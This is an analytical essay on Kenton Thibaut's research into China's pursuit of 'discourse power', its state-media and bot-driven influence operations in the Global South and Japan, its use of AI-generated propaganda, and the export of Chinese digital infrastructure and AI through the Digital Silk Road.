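# Kenton Thibaut on China's AI ambitions and information operations

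## Who is Kenton Thibaut, and what does she mean by China's "discourse power"?

Kenton Thibaut is a political scientist who studies how China's government uses information and digital technology to gain influence abroad. She is senior resident China fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. She is also a senior fellow in the Indo-Pacific Security Initiative of the council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. According to her DFRLab profile, *Kenton Thibaut*, she spent five years before joining the lab advising multinational companies on Chinese government relations and regulatory risk. She also did research at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, on how China's political elite makes decisions. Her doctorate, from Georgetown University, is on the social and political reasons countries have different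 rules on moving data across borders. She lived in mainland China and Taiwan for more than five years and knows Mandarin, which matters because much of her evidence is in Chinese.

The Atlantic Council set up the lab in 2016 and credits it with more than 1,000 investigations of influence operations and other digital threats. Its researchers work from open sources, material that anyone can find and check. In *Chinese Discourse Power*, the report on which much of her later work rests, Thibaut (2022) reads party directives, leaders' speeches and Chinese journal articles, and links to archived copies in case the originals disappear. She then compares these statements of intent with evidence of activity. Some of that evidence comes from data that Twitter released in 2019 on almost 23,000 accounts originating in China. Up to August 2017 the accounts had sent 761 tweets in Chinese; in October they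 sent 37,935 and in November 47,041. Thibaut connects the jump with Western reports about the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The dates fit, though the counts don't show what caused it. She also cites a post on the messaging platform WeChat in which a Chinese students' association in Glasgow advertised for singers for a patriotic video. She writes that members of the choir "likely" turned up later at a demonstration against the Hong Kong protesters. Such hedges are typical of the method, because open sources show what officials wrote down and what people did in public but seldom show who gave the order.

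### The idea

Thibaut defines discourse power (话语权) as the ability to set the global agenda and to shape norms and values so that they legitimise a state's power and make it easier to use. Chinese officials and scholars use the term for an ability they believe the United States has and China lacks. It consists of the power to speak, which is the ability to state a coherent vision of world order, and the power to be heard, which is the ability to get audiences to receive and accept that vision. Once enough governments accept the vision, it becomes norms of conduct and, more tangibly, rules and technical standards.

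The Chinese scholars Thibaut cites take the United States as their model of discourse power. In their view, Washington persuaded the world that its own ideas of democracy and human rights were universal, and built institutions that put those ideas into practice. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank often tie their money to market reforms and democratic governance, so a government that needs a loan has to act on values it may not share. The scholars draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault and the idea that whoever produces the knowledge of right and wrong trains others to behave accordingly. The combative vocabulary comes from Mao, as when Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo in 2021 to attend to "the strategy and art of public opinion struggle".

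Thibaut treats journal articles as evidence of state policy because, she says, the party often commissions them. In 2022, for example, a foundation supervised by a party department paid for a paper on raising China's discourse power, written by a professor at the party's training school. Commissioned articles are therefore better evidence of official thinking than academic opinion usually is, although the party does not necessarily follow their advice.

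### From "rule taker" to the New Era

For thirty years after Deng Xiaoping began to open the economy in 1978, China's leaders put up with being a "rule taker" in a system that others had designed. They wanted stability and growth at home, and output per head rose from about $200 to more than $3,400 by 2008. In foreign policy, Deng's advice was that China should hide its capabilities and bide its time.

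Thibaut places the break in 2008 and attributes it partly to the financial crisis, which hurt the West badly. China's economy still grew by 8.7 per cent in 2009 and 10.4 per cent in 2010, and many in the leadership concluded that the West was in decline. She also cites public pressure for a tougher line. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the party had invested heavily in patriotic education about the "century of humiliation" at foreign hands. By the mid-2000s young nationalists, who found one another online, were demanding a tougher line, and in 2008 they campaigned against CNN and the BBC over coverage of Tibetan protests before the Beijing Olympics. The government's language changed too. Thibaut cites a count by the China scholar Michael Swaine of state-media articles that invoked China's "core interests" in foreign policy, which rose from one in 2001 to 260 in 2009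 and 325 in 2010.

China's leaders were fearful as well as confident. Chinese writers complained that the West used its "discourse hegemony" to portray China's rise as a threat. Document No. 9, an internal party paper from April 2013, treated belief in universal values as a danger to the party's legitimacy. Thibaut's account depends on both motives, because a leadership that felt only confident would have had less reason to care what foreigners said about it.

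Xi, who took over the party in November 2012, made discourse power a personal priority. Some Chinese academics divide the country's modern history into "three afflictions": foreign aggression, poverty and foreign criticism. They credit Mao with overcoming the first and Deng the second, which leaves the third to Xi. In The China Project's *Xi's push for discourse power*, an interview that followed her report, Thibaut says that gaining discourse power therefore matters to his own legacy as well as to the state. China's "rejuvenation" is due to be completed by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

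Xi's government has also proposed its own concepts to replace Western ones. For instance, it defines human rights as each country's right to a development path that suits its "national conditions", which places the state's economic plans ahead of personal liberties. Officials can promote such concepts through the Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure programme Xi launched in 2013. Under it, 146 countries had signed memoranda by March 2022. The party wrote Xi's doctrine into its guiding ideology at its 19th Congress in 2017 (Thibaut's report gives the year as 2018).

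### The machinery

The other half of Xi's effort was administrative. Under the slogan of "top-level design," he put the party's Central Committee, which he heads, in direct charge of work that ministries had handled more freely. A March 2018 plan extended the party's control across the bureaucracy. In diplomacy, for example, when Thibaut wrote in 2022, the country's chief diplomat headed a party office and outranked the foreign minister. Thibaut groups the main bodies by the part of discourse power they serve.

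| Body | Task in Thibaut's account | Part served |
|---|---|---|
| Central Propaganda Department | Sets the ideological line and instructs state media | To speak |
| Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Regulates online propaganda; drafts digital rules and standards to promote abroad | To speak |
| Foreign Affairs Commission | Sets diplomatic strategy | To speak |
| Political work arm of the military | Promotes a good image of the army and the party | To speak |
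| United Front Work Department | Turns party guidance into external propaganda; cultivates influential foreigners | Both |
| International Liaison Department | Deals with foreign political parties; claims ties with more than 600 | To be heard |
| State Council Information Office | Publicises Chinese ideas of governance; oversees the newspaper *China Daily* | To be heard |
| Universities, firms and media companies | Carry the message through exchanges, training and broadcasting | To be heard |

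The United Front Work Department is the least familiar of these to outsiders and perhaps the most important, since its job is to find foreign politicians, scholars and businesspeople who will make China's case in their own countries. Thibaut cites an estimate that central and regional united front bodies spent more than $2.6 billion in 2019, which exceeded the Foreign Ministry's budget. Most of that money was spent within China, but almost a quarter went to external propaganda.

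The scheme makes the Chinese government look more unified than it is. Thibaut acknowledges in a footnote that Chinese policy often comes out of bargaining between ministries, state companies and provinces with competing interests, and that she writes "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) for all of them for simplicity. When she attributes a single strategy to "China", she may be simplifying in the same way.

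### Why the internet, and why the Global South

China came late to the older media, and nobody in Beijing expected to displace CNN, the BBC, Facebook and Twitter there. Chinese writers complain that these companies spread Western values wherever they operate. New technology offers China a fresh start. One Chinese official wrote in 2020 that the digital economy "is prompting a reshuffle" in which China could move first. China also had a defensive reason to develop its own technology. Xi warned in 2016 that an internet company dependent on foreigners for its core components is like a house on someone else's foundation.

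China focuses on the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, because it sees little chance of success elsewhere. Zhang Zhizhou, whom Thibaut calls one of the most influential scholars of discourse power, holds that Western societies will not accept Chinese principles because their Christian culture is too different. Another scholar, He Jianhua, advised Beijing in 2017 to look for "entry points" and named development as the best, because in that area China has "little political resistance, many friends". In these countries, Chinese diplomats can appeal to a shared history of poverty and foreign domination and offer cheap equipment.

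Cyber sovereignty (网络主权), the norm that each state may fully control the internet within its borders, combines the two choices. The phrase appeared in a Chinese government white paper in 2010, and Xi presented the idea as a principle for the whole world in 2015 at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts each year in Wuzhen. It competes with the view, common among Western democracies, that companies, engineers and civil society should help govern the network alongside governments. Under cyber sovereignty, governments settle matters with one another, and a state may censor, store or inspect what passes through its territory without any other state having standing to object.

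The appeal extends well beyond censors. Senegal borrowed from China to have the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei build a $79 million data centre in Dakar, so that it could bring government data home from servers in the West. President Macky Sall praised the project as a gain for "digital sovereignty". Thibaut sees a contradiction. Beijing promises each country control over its digital future, while Chinese firms build the equipment and Chinese delegates promote standards that, she argues, leave the data within Beijing's reach. She bases her claim about Beijing's access on Chinese law and other analysts' readings of the proposed standards, and gives no example of Beijing taking a customer's data.

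### Does China export authoritarianism?

Thibaut's most contested claim is that Beijing hardly minds why other governments support its vision. A democracy might support cyber sovereignty to free itself from American platforms, while a dictatorship might do so to silence its opponents. Chinese strategy, she writes, is not "an attempt to turn the world into an authoritarian stage". In the interview with The China Project, she objects to the phrase "exporting authoritarianism" because it suggests "authoritarian evangelism", a campaign to change countries from within, and because it denies the agency of the countries buying Chinese technology. On her account, Beijing is promoting China itself as a responsible world power. Sellers adapt their pitch to the customer, presenting a technology to Zimbabwe's rulers as a means of controlling civil society and to South Africa's as a means of fighting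 crime. She draws support from a 2020 study by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who found that local problems drive countries' demand for Chinese surveillance equipment.

Thibaut supports the statement that Beijing is agnostic about other governments' politics with a footnote to a 2004 Chinese embassy text on the principles of peaceful coexistence. The text is rather thin evidence of motive, because a government that did want to spread its system would say the same.

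Niva Yau came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024), published by the Atlantic Council, Thibaut's own institution. Yau obtained Chinese Ministry of Commerce files on 795 online training programmes for foreign officials, with 21,123 participants in 2021 and 2022. She classed about 25 per cent as "clearly authoritarian", meaning they taught practices that liberal democracies widely regard as violations of personal freedom, such as control of the media, and another 10 per cent as potentially so. Politics also appeared in the rest. Courses on beekeeping and bamboo forestry opened with the party's guiding principles, and a seminar on port management for Central and Eastern European countries included sessions on China's reforms and its handling of the pandemic. Yau infers that Beijing is promoting autocracy as the way to get rich. She had course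 descriptions but not the lectures, and she did not try to measure whether the programmes persuaded anyone.

Police training offers a second test. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *China's Foreign Police Training*, documented 863 courses held since 2000 for officers from 138 countries. The trainees came from both democracies and autocracies, and much of the teaching concerned ordinary crime. But Chinese instructors also trained the presidential guard of the Central African Republic and Cuba's Black Berets, forces whose work includes protecting a regime from its own people. Greitens, whose earlier study Thibaut relies on, supplies evidence for both sides. A leak of more than 600 gigabytes from Geedge Networks, a firm whose co-founder helped create China's internet censorship system, also supplies evidence for both. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt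 and Road*, found that Geedge had deployed its filtering technology in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan. Local staff choose what to block, much as Thibaut's emphasis on the buyer would predict, and the files contain no explicit order from the Chinese state. But Geedge updates the system from China, and when one client exposes a tool for evading censorship, the others can block it almost at once.

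This evidence shows that China exports methods of rule as well as roads and cables. Thibaut never claimed otherwise, as her Zimbabwean example shows. Her claim is about what Beijing wants, and Yau's files weaken it. A lecture that credits one-party rule with China's prosperity is an argument about how to govern, so this kind of "China evangelism" is hard to distinguish from authoritarian evangelism. Thibaut's own 2022 report describes the International Liaison Department as "proselytizing the efficacy of its governance system" in Latin America. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that Beijing does not make adopting its political system a condition of doing business. A case in which China withheld a loan or a network because a government was democratic would refute this, but neither Yau nor Tong and Cai report one.

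In her later work, Thibaut focuses on the order between states and says little about the regimes within them. In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, Thibaut (2026) writes that Beijing seeks a "state-centric alternative digital order" that puts government control above rights, and she counts worries about surveillance exports among the weaknesses of Beijing's approach. Such an order suits autocrats whether or not Beijing cares who governs other countries, and she and Yau disagree less about the consequences than about Beijing's motives.

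## How does China try to influence foreign audiences, and what has AI changed?

Thibaut set out what China's leaders want in her first report. In the sequel, *Capabilities and Impact* (August 2023), she assesses how much of it they have achieved. She organises her assessment around media convergence (融媒体), a policy that combines domestic and foreign propaganda, the channels that carry it and the oversight of those channels in one system. She divides the policy into three prongs: expanding channels, adapting content and shaping governance. Many of her cases come from sub-Saharan Africa, where all three are easy to see.

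### Expanding channels

China tries to influence foreign audiences mostly through state news organisations, chiefly the Xinhua news agency, the broadcaster CGTN and the newspapers *People's Daily* and *China Daily*. In 2009 the government announced about $7.25 billion to expand them abroad. Xinhua both sets up its own outlets ("shipbuilding") and uses foreign platforms such as Facebook ("borrowing a boat"). By January 2021 it was distributing about 7,300 items a day in fifteen languages. Its bureaus receive the Central Propaganda Department's editorial instructions through Chinese embassies, and its correspondents send the party leadership confidential memos on local politics.

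Chinese state media have many followers on Facebook and Twitter, but their posts get little engagement. In March 2023 CGTN had 119 million followers on Facebook, about twice as many as BBC News and more than six times as many as the *New York Times*. On Twitter the *Times* led CGTN by 54.9 million to 13.1 million. Few of CGTN's followers can be in mainland China, which blocks both sites, but Thibaut warns that some may be bots. She cites the researcher Qingjiang Yao, who analysed 800 state-media posts on the two platforms and found an average of 1,026 likes, 71 shares and 21 comments per post. That is very little for pages with tens of millions of followers, most of whom either never see the posts or don't care about them.

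Foreign editors are hard to win over as well. Local outlets in French-speaking Africa reproduced Russian news content seven times more often than Chinese content, according to a 2021 study that Thibaut cites. The Chinese stories promoted China and contained little about Africa, and editors who ran them did so largely because they were free.

Xi has centralised propaganda, but Chinese officials and state media still sometimes contradict each other. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, claimed on Twitter that COVID-19 had originated at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland with a biological laboratory. The Central Propaganda Department reportedly had no warning, and *People's Daily* promoted an interview in which China's ambassador in Washington called such talk "crazy". But the claim proved popular with the Chinese public, and by May state media were promoting it too.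 DFRLab later mapped the accounts that spread related hashtags up to November 2021, and found that the one whose removal would have disrupted the network most belonged to a cultural counsellor at the Chinese embassy in Pakistan.

### Adapting content

Chinese government-funded reviews found that stilted, propagandistic language put foreign audiences off. Officials' remedy is "precise communication" (精准传播), or tailoring a message to a particular audience, which requires data. Nebula, a Beijing company that signed a contract with the state broadcaster's international arm in 2016, collects news and social media posts from dozens of countries. It analyses what people there think of China and measures how far their views fall short of what Chinese media hoped for. The People's Liberation Army is also a client, and Thibaut warns that it could use such data for psychological warfare against Taiwan.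 However, her account of Nebula relies largely on the company's own publicity, and Nebula has reason to exaggerate how well its tools work.

State media also hide where a story comes from. *China Daily* buys space in foreign newspapers for China Watch, a monthly column that appears in more than forty outlets in twenty countries. The online versions often have no label saying a government supplied the text. Two media scholars, Yaoyao Dai and Luwei Luqiu, tested this kind of advertising in a survey experiment. Readers had trouble telling it from news, whatever their education, and found it more convincing on an independent site than on a government one. Those who recognized it as advertising trusted the host site less.

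Newsrooms get other material free under content-sharing agreements. In June 2022, more than 80 per cent of the China-related articles published by the state-owned Kenya Broadcasting Corporation came directly from Chinese state media. Beijing also gains influence through ownership. After Chinese state entities invested in South Africa's Independent Media in 2013, coverage of human rights in China fell by about 85 per cent at one of the group's papers, the *Cape Times*. This is some of the best evidence Thibaut offers because it compares the same paper before and after the investment, though other things may have changed there at the same time.

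In Zimbabwe the pressure was public. The ruling party's newspaper accused journalists and campaigners who criticised Chinese mining of working for the United States. The Chinese embassy repeated the accusation on Twitter with the hashtag #Mr1k, which referred to an unsubstantiated claim that Washington paid $1,000 for each negative story. Use of the hashtag peaked on 6 May 2022, the day a coalition of some 75 civil society groups published a letter against Chinese business practices. Over a year it appeared in users' feeds 5.91 million times, but most uses were retweets, which can be a sign of fake amplification. The embassy's most successful tweet, which named two opposition figures whom police had previously arrested, drew only 1,100 engagements. The campaign was weak as persuasion, but the tweet may still have worked as a warning to the two people it named, an effect that engagement counts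 can't measure.

### Shaping governance

China tries to influence foreign audiences partly through governance, which determines what they can read and say. Its main instrument is technical standards, but Chinese agencies and firms also train foreign officials, sell monitoring equipment to their governments and advise on legislation. Thibaut describes a feedback loop in which the trainees go home, buy Chinese technology and pass laws that enshrine cyber sovereignty, which makes it easier for China to become more involved.

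Uganda is one of Thibaut's examples. In July 2017 CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company, signed a preliminary agreement to help the government monitor and prevent "social media abuse". It then built up the surveillance capacity of the police and the Uganda Communications Commission. In January 2021 the commission shut down the internet the day before an election that kept President Yoweri Museveni in office. Thibaut doesn't show that Chinese equipment or advice played a part in the shutdown, though the sequence is suggestive. A regulator can order telephone companies to disconnect their customers without either.

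Tanzania shows both the appeal of China's example and its limits. At a meeting that the Chinese internet regulator co-hosted in 2017, a Tanzanian deputy minister praised China for blocking foreign social media and replacing them with "homegrown sites that are safe, constructive and popular", and said Tanzania hadn't yet managed this. Governments can copy China's laws quickly but not platforms like WeChat, and without domestic platforms they have to censor foreign-run services that their citizens want.

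### Local voices in three regions

In *China's Discourse Power Operations in the Global South*, Thibaut, Kargar and Suárez Pérez (2022) looked more closely at how Beijing gets foreigners to speak for it. They first used Chinese policy documents, scholarship and state media to identify the messages Beijing wanted to spread in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. They then traced the diplomatic and media channels in each region. Finally, they followed messages about the pandemic in one country per region, comparing what Chinese state accounts posted with what local officials, media and supporters posted.

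Chinese scholars call the idea behind this tactic the "subcutaneous injection" (皮下注射) theory. Foreign "friends" understand their own country, so they can spread a Chinese message there faster than Beijing could. The name echoes the "hypodermic needle" model of early communication research, which assumed that audiences passively absorb what they hear. Later researchers largely abandoned that assumption, and the three cases offer little evidence for it.

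In South Africa the message was the Fort Detrick story. On 3 September 2021 Shannon Ebrahim called for an investigation of the base. She was foreign editor of Independent Online, a news site in which Chinese state entities hold 20 per cent. Her article closely resembled a statement that China's foreign ministry had issued eight days earlier. The Chinese embassy posted the article the same day, and a week later *People's Daily* presented it as the view of "S. African media". The resemblance doesn't show that anyone instructed Ebrahim. It is also unclear how many people such material reaches. Most of the original posts about China that the researchers collected from six of the group's Twitter accounts had drawn fewer than a dozen likes.

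The Venezuelan numbers are much larger. China delivered 500,000 vaccine doses on 1 March 2021, and at 6:04 the next morning then-president Nicolás Maduro's communications ministry declared #VacunaEsperanzaYVida ("vaccine, hope and life") its hashtag of the day. Accounts posted it 15,565 times in the following hour. Retweets and quotations made up 93 per cent of these posts, and the researchers treat anything above 85 per cent as a sign of manipulation. Twitter later suspended most of the busiest accounts. A smart-card scheme that the Chinese company ZTE helped to set up let Venezuelans earn money for spreading official hashtags. The campaign praised China and let Maduro blame US sanctions for the state of the vaccination effort. But it was a Venezuelan campaign, and the figures measure activity the government was paying for, not what Venezuelans thought of China.

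The Iranian case is tiny by comparison. In three months of 2021, 134 accounts posted a hashtag about "the crime of sanctions" together with the word "vaccine" 197 times, and only four of those posts were original tweets. Thibaut and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the operations had "clear impacts", eroding democratic institutions in South Africa and bolstering authoritarianism in Venezuela and Iran. This goes further than their evidence, which shows governments and a friendly editor repeating Chinese messages, often for their own reasons, but doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's mind.

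More recent operations use other people's voices without their permission. In June 2026 DFRLab reported that a Chinese network was exploiting the Facebook pages of Filipino activists to attack the Philippine government.

### What AI has added

In 2023 Thibaut discussed AI mainly as a way to study audiences. Chinese researchers were already considering other uses. Papers on AI and news media in China's main academic database rose from 58 in 2016 to 447 in 2018. A 2019 study she quotes proposed using "intelligent human-machine dialogue" to follow up with foreigners in their own language after a message had reached them.

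The most visible use of AI so far has been a simpler one, making videos for state media. The Diplomat (2025) describes "Fractured America", a CGTN series that uses AI-generated images and voices to portray American workers in turmoil. Microsoft's analysts judged such propaganda "relatively high-quality" and said it drew more engagement.

Thibaut examined a later example in DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026), written a week after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had posted an AI-generated English-language parody of a popular meme song on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The video mocked American interventions in Iraq, Syria and Venezuela in the irreverent style of President Trump's own posts. Fake accounts promoted it on X, where AI-generated posts claimed that the United States was after Venezuela's oil. Thibaut considers these accounts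 "likely" Chinese because they behaved like bots and mixed politics with generic spam, a mixture typical of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence campaign.

The video received more than 2.1 million likes in China but hardly any genuine attention on X. Hashtags about the foreign ministry's response ranked first for hours on the Chinese platform Weibo, and a question about the arrest drew 43 million views on the site Zhihu. Thibaut takes the choice of English as a sign that CCTV wanted a foreign audience, in which case the video failed to reach it. But the figures are equally consistent with CCTV aiming at a domestic audience, since Chinese viewers can also enjoy a joke mocking America in English.

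Thibaut argues that Beijing needs only to create enough doubt among allies and sceptics to weaken confidence in the United States, not to persuade everyone. The "strategic information effects", she writes, "are already in motion". She doesn't report any measure of this doubt, how many fake accounts she found, or how many people saw their posts. An American military operation that alarms allies would create doubt even without CCTV, so it would be difficult to tell how much the videos had added.

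Independent figures also suggest a small effect. ISD, a research institute that tracks online manipulation, compared state-linked posts about the operation on X, Facebook and Instagram. Russian posts averaged nearly 900 likes and shares, almost three times as many as Chinese ones. DDIA, which studies online debate in the Americas, counted at least 80,000 posts about the episode in the United States and Venezuela in four days, with 806 million interactions, or about 10,000 per post. The samples differ, but Chinese posts were evidently a very small part of the conversation.

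Chinese state media have kept trying to influence foreign audiences. Newsday reported that their animation about the Iran war was the latest of several that mocked the United States as a global bully. ChinaTalk points out that the White House does much the same, and has spliced footage of bombings in Iran with clips of SpongeBob. AI has made such videos cheap for everyone to produce, which makes it harder for any one government's video to stand out.

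### Operations against Japan

Japan is a different kind of target, a rich democracy whose public already worries about foreign manipulation. In DFRLab's *Japan’s technology paradox* (2025), Thibaut and Dylan Plung, a Japan specialist at the National Bureau of Asian Research, draw mainly on other people's investigations. Microsoft documented a coordinated Chinese campaign against Japan's release of wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2023. The newspaper *Nikkei* found nearly 200 fake accounts on X spreading misleading videos supporting independence for Okinawa, the prefecture with a permanent American military presence. The videos attracted notable engagement, but they were mostly in Chinese, which is poorly suited to reaching Okinawans. DFRLab itself analysed reposts on X between May 2023 and July 2024 and found that pro-China, pro-Russia and conspiracy-minded communities of Japanese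 speakers were amplifying one another, although people can do that without direction from Beijing.

Plung and Thibaut also write that the Fukushima campaign "likely contributed" to anti-Japanese violence in China, including the fatal stabbing of a Japanese child in Shenzhen in September 2024. They offer no evidence about the attacker's motives. If they are right, the campaign did its worst harm by influencing Chinese readers.

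Beijing has since begun to spread its messages more openly. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Normalising disinformation* reports that earlier campaigns against Japan relied heavily on covert networks, while those of 2025 increasingly used state media and diplomats' accounts. Part of the intended audience was in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan’s Security Normalization* reports that China also patrolled around the disputed Senkaku islands on 357 days of 2025, while its state media relentlessly criticised Japan's "new militarism". Any change in Japanese opinion could therefore be due more to the patrols than to the propaganda.

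### Do the operations work?

The strongest evidence that Chinese messages can persuade comes from an experiment in nineteen countries by Daniel Mattingly of Yale and colleagues, which Thibaut describes in her 2023 report. Among participants who saw a representative set of Chinese propaganda, the share who preferred China's political system to America's rose from 16 to 54 per cent, with especially large gains in Africa and Latin America. Participants who saw messages from both governments still moved towards China. But the researchers showed the propaganda to people who might never have clicked on it. Together with the low engagement on social media, the result suggests that attracting an audience is a bigger problem for Beijing than the content of its messages.

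Thibaut conceded in the same report that Chinese state media are less popular than Western media, but argued that public opinion can be the wrong measure of China's influence. Where a small elite makes the decisions, Beijing may care about that elite and hardly at all about winning "hearts and minds". The Zimbabwean case fits this argument, and so does a study that she and her colleagues cited in 2022. It found that between 2001 and 2018 African governments voted with China more often at the United Nations as Chinese investment in their countries grew. But a government may vote with China because of that investment without accepting any Chinese ideas, and Thibaut's own definition of discourse power requires it to accept them. Her argument explains how China can have influence even where its propaganda is weak, but it also makes the propaganda less important than her reports suggest.

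### What governments should do

Plung and Thibaut recommend that democracies monitor Chinese operations jointly, require platforms to publish quarterly reports on covert state activity, and modernise government digital systems. The case for compulsory reporting is good because Microsoft, Meta and Google disclosed much of the evidence about Japan voluntarily and could stop. The case for modernisation is weaker. They point out that 95 per cent of Japanese businesses still used fax machines, and that outdated equipment disrupted Volodymyr Zelensky's video address to parliament in 2022. Old technology may slow official replies to false stories, but they don't show that it makes citizens easier to mislead.

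*Effective US government strategies to address China's information influence* (Thibaut, 2024) discussed in July 2024 how the US government could respond. Within a year, the government had closed several of the offices that worked on the problem. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which coordinated federal efforts against foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress did not extend its mandate. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had taken over the center's work. Newsday reported that by the time of the Iran war animations, the United States was promising to do more to counter anti-American messages from abroad.

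## How does Chinese AI spread abroad, and what alternative does she propose?

Chinese equipment has done far better abroad than Chinese propaganda. By 2021 Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70 per cent of its 4G networks. In her February 2026 brief on AI cooperation, Thibaut explains how such networks make it easier for Chinese AI to spread. The brief is about the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road Initiative that covers networks, data centres, AI and related services abroad.

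### Why China exports its technology

Years of state investment have left Chinese high-tech firms with more capacity than customers at home can absorb. High-tech exports rose from about $360 billion in 2009 to $856 billion in 2024. Rich countries have restricted Chinese suppliers on security grounds, so firms look to the Global South for growth. Huawei and ZTE depend heavily on foreign sales, while China's big e-commerce companies still earn most of their revenue at home. Huawei took in about $5.8 billion in Africa in 2019. Thibaut adds a political motive to these economic ones, which is to build a state-centred digital order.

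Together, these motives suggest an AI strategy aimed at getting Chinese systems used as widely and cheaply as possible. China's 2017 national AI plan already called for joint research centres and common standards with Belt and Road countries. A seller that mainly needs customers can do well with a cheap model somewhat behind the best American one. But excess capacity explains the export of networks better than the export of AI, because US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and leave it little computing power to spare. Chinese AI spreads abroad partly because developers have learned to manage without those chips. Thibaut notes that for many purposes their models run on weaker hardware, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, which suits buyers who can't afford better.

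### From cables to services

China's economic planning agency outlined the idea in 2015, and until 2019 the programme mostly meant fibre-optic cables, phone networks and smart-city equipment. Then Washington began pressing its partners to reject Chinese hardware. Beijing talked about the programme much less, and provinces took it over. One dataset Thibaut cites lists 21 central plans for 2015 to 2019 and 42 provincial documents for 2021 alone.

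In October 2023, Xi announced a shift "from hard connectivity to soft connectivity", meaning e-commerce, scientific exchange and AI governance. That year fourteen developing countries agreed to work with China on cloud computing, AI for farms and factories, and online public services. In May 2025 China announced a programme to build AI skills, mainly in the Global South, alongside its AI diplomacy at the United Nations.

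Asia is the programme's core. In Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, smart-city projects add AI surveillance and traffic management to networks that Chinese firms have already built. Africa comes next. Huawei and ZTE expanded there in the 2000s because they struggled to enter Europe and the United States, and they used the continent to train junior engineers and win customers. The programme is at an earlier stage in Latin America because the region is far from China and close to the United States. In the Middle East, governments with large modernisation plans are willing partners, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime has a $207 million venture with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

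Nobody knows what all this has cost, but AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, estimates that China had committed more than $74 billion to Digital Silk Road projects by 2021. AI was a small part of Chinese lending at first. RAND and AidData found 155 AI-related projects worth $4.5 billion between 2000 and 2017.

### The Chinese tech stack

Chinese firms increasingly sell networks, cloud services, applications and governance rules together. Thibaut calls this combination the Chinese tech stack and argues that buying one layer gives a customer reasons to buy the next.

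| Layer | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Mobile networks, fibre and undersea cables | Huawei's 4G networks in Africa |
| Cloud | Data centres and rented computing | Alibaba and Huawei data centres in Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand |
| Applications | Smart-city systems, digital government, AI models | Huawei's Safe City, which the company claims to have supplied to more than 700 cities |
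| Governance | Technical standards, compliance tools, model policies | 108 standards agreements with 65 standards bodies and international organisations |

She describes the mechanism in general terms, which a hypothetical city can illustrate. The city buys Huawei cameras to fight crime, and a loan from a Chinese state bank keeps the initial cost low. Soon the cameras record more video than the police can watch, so the city adds image-recognition software, picking the product that already works with its cameras. National law requires the video to stay in the country, so a Chinese cloud company builds a data centre nearby. Technicians train on these systems, and officials write the next tender to match the equipment they have.

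Five years later, a rival offers better software for less money. To switch, the city would have to convert its archive, retrain its staff, adapt or replace the cameras, and run both systems during the change, all while repaying the loan. Unless the rival's offer saves more than switching costs, the city is locked in to its current supplier, even though nobody has forbidden it to leave.

Customers of Amazon or Microsoft also face switching costs, but the Chinese version covers more layers of technology, and the state does more to help sell them. Policy banks, which lend in support of government aims, finance foreign governments' purchases of Chinese equipment, and Chinese chambers of commerce abroad introduce buyers to sellers. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud services commonly cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, partly because of cheap state credit and partly because price wars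 in China have pushed costs down.

Some of Thibaut's figures for the cloud layer look too high. She says Chinese firms hold the entire market in Malaysia and Thailand, and nearly all of the 30 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure that American companies don't own. The global figure would leave almost nothing for European, Japanese and Korean providers.

Thibaut treats open models, which anyone can download and run, as part of the stack's appeal, along with the range of languages they support. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, whereas Meta's Llama 4 supports twelve. A free model may attract customers to the stack, but it gives them less reason to stay than a camera network does, because a government can run Qwen3 on an American cloud or its own machines without buying any other Chinese product.

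### Strategy or slogan?

Thibaut calls the Digital Silk Road a flexible framework in which Beijing sets broad priorities and firms and provinces carry out the projects, sometimes attaching the label to ones they had already planned. Cheng and Zeng (2023) go further in *“Digital Silk Road” as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy*, arguing that company interests dominate.

Their history of the name "Digital Silk Road" is persuasive. In March 2015 three government bodies proposed an "Information Silk Road" of optical cables, which was mostly work for state-owned telecoms companies. Four months later the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which had played little part in the Belt and Road, introduced the name "Digital Silk Road" and included internet companies in the plan. Those companies then defined it to suit themselves. Alibaba took it to mean global e-commerce, and Tencent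 took it to mean the export of digital culture. Alibaba promoted its trade platform as part of the Belt and Road, but its founder, Jack Ma, said of the platform, "This is our own initiative." In Southeast Asia the Alibaba-owned shopping site Lazada competed for customers with Shopee, which Tencent backed.

This evidence refutes the idea of a master plan, which Thibaut mostly avoids, though in one passage she describes a "state-directed strategy" of bundling AI with ports and traffic systems. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Beijing has strategic aims. Cheng and Zeng's best cases come from e-commerce, where firms sell to shoppers. Telecoms networks are bought by governments and phone companies, often with loans from Chinese state banks, and the terms of those loans reflect Beijing's intent. A firm like Huawei can therefore pursue its own profit and still expand where the state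 has made it profitable to do so.

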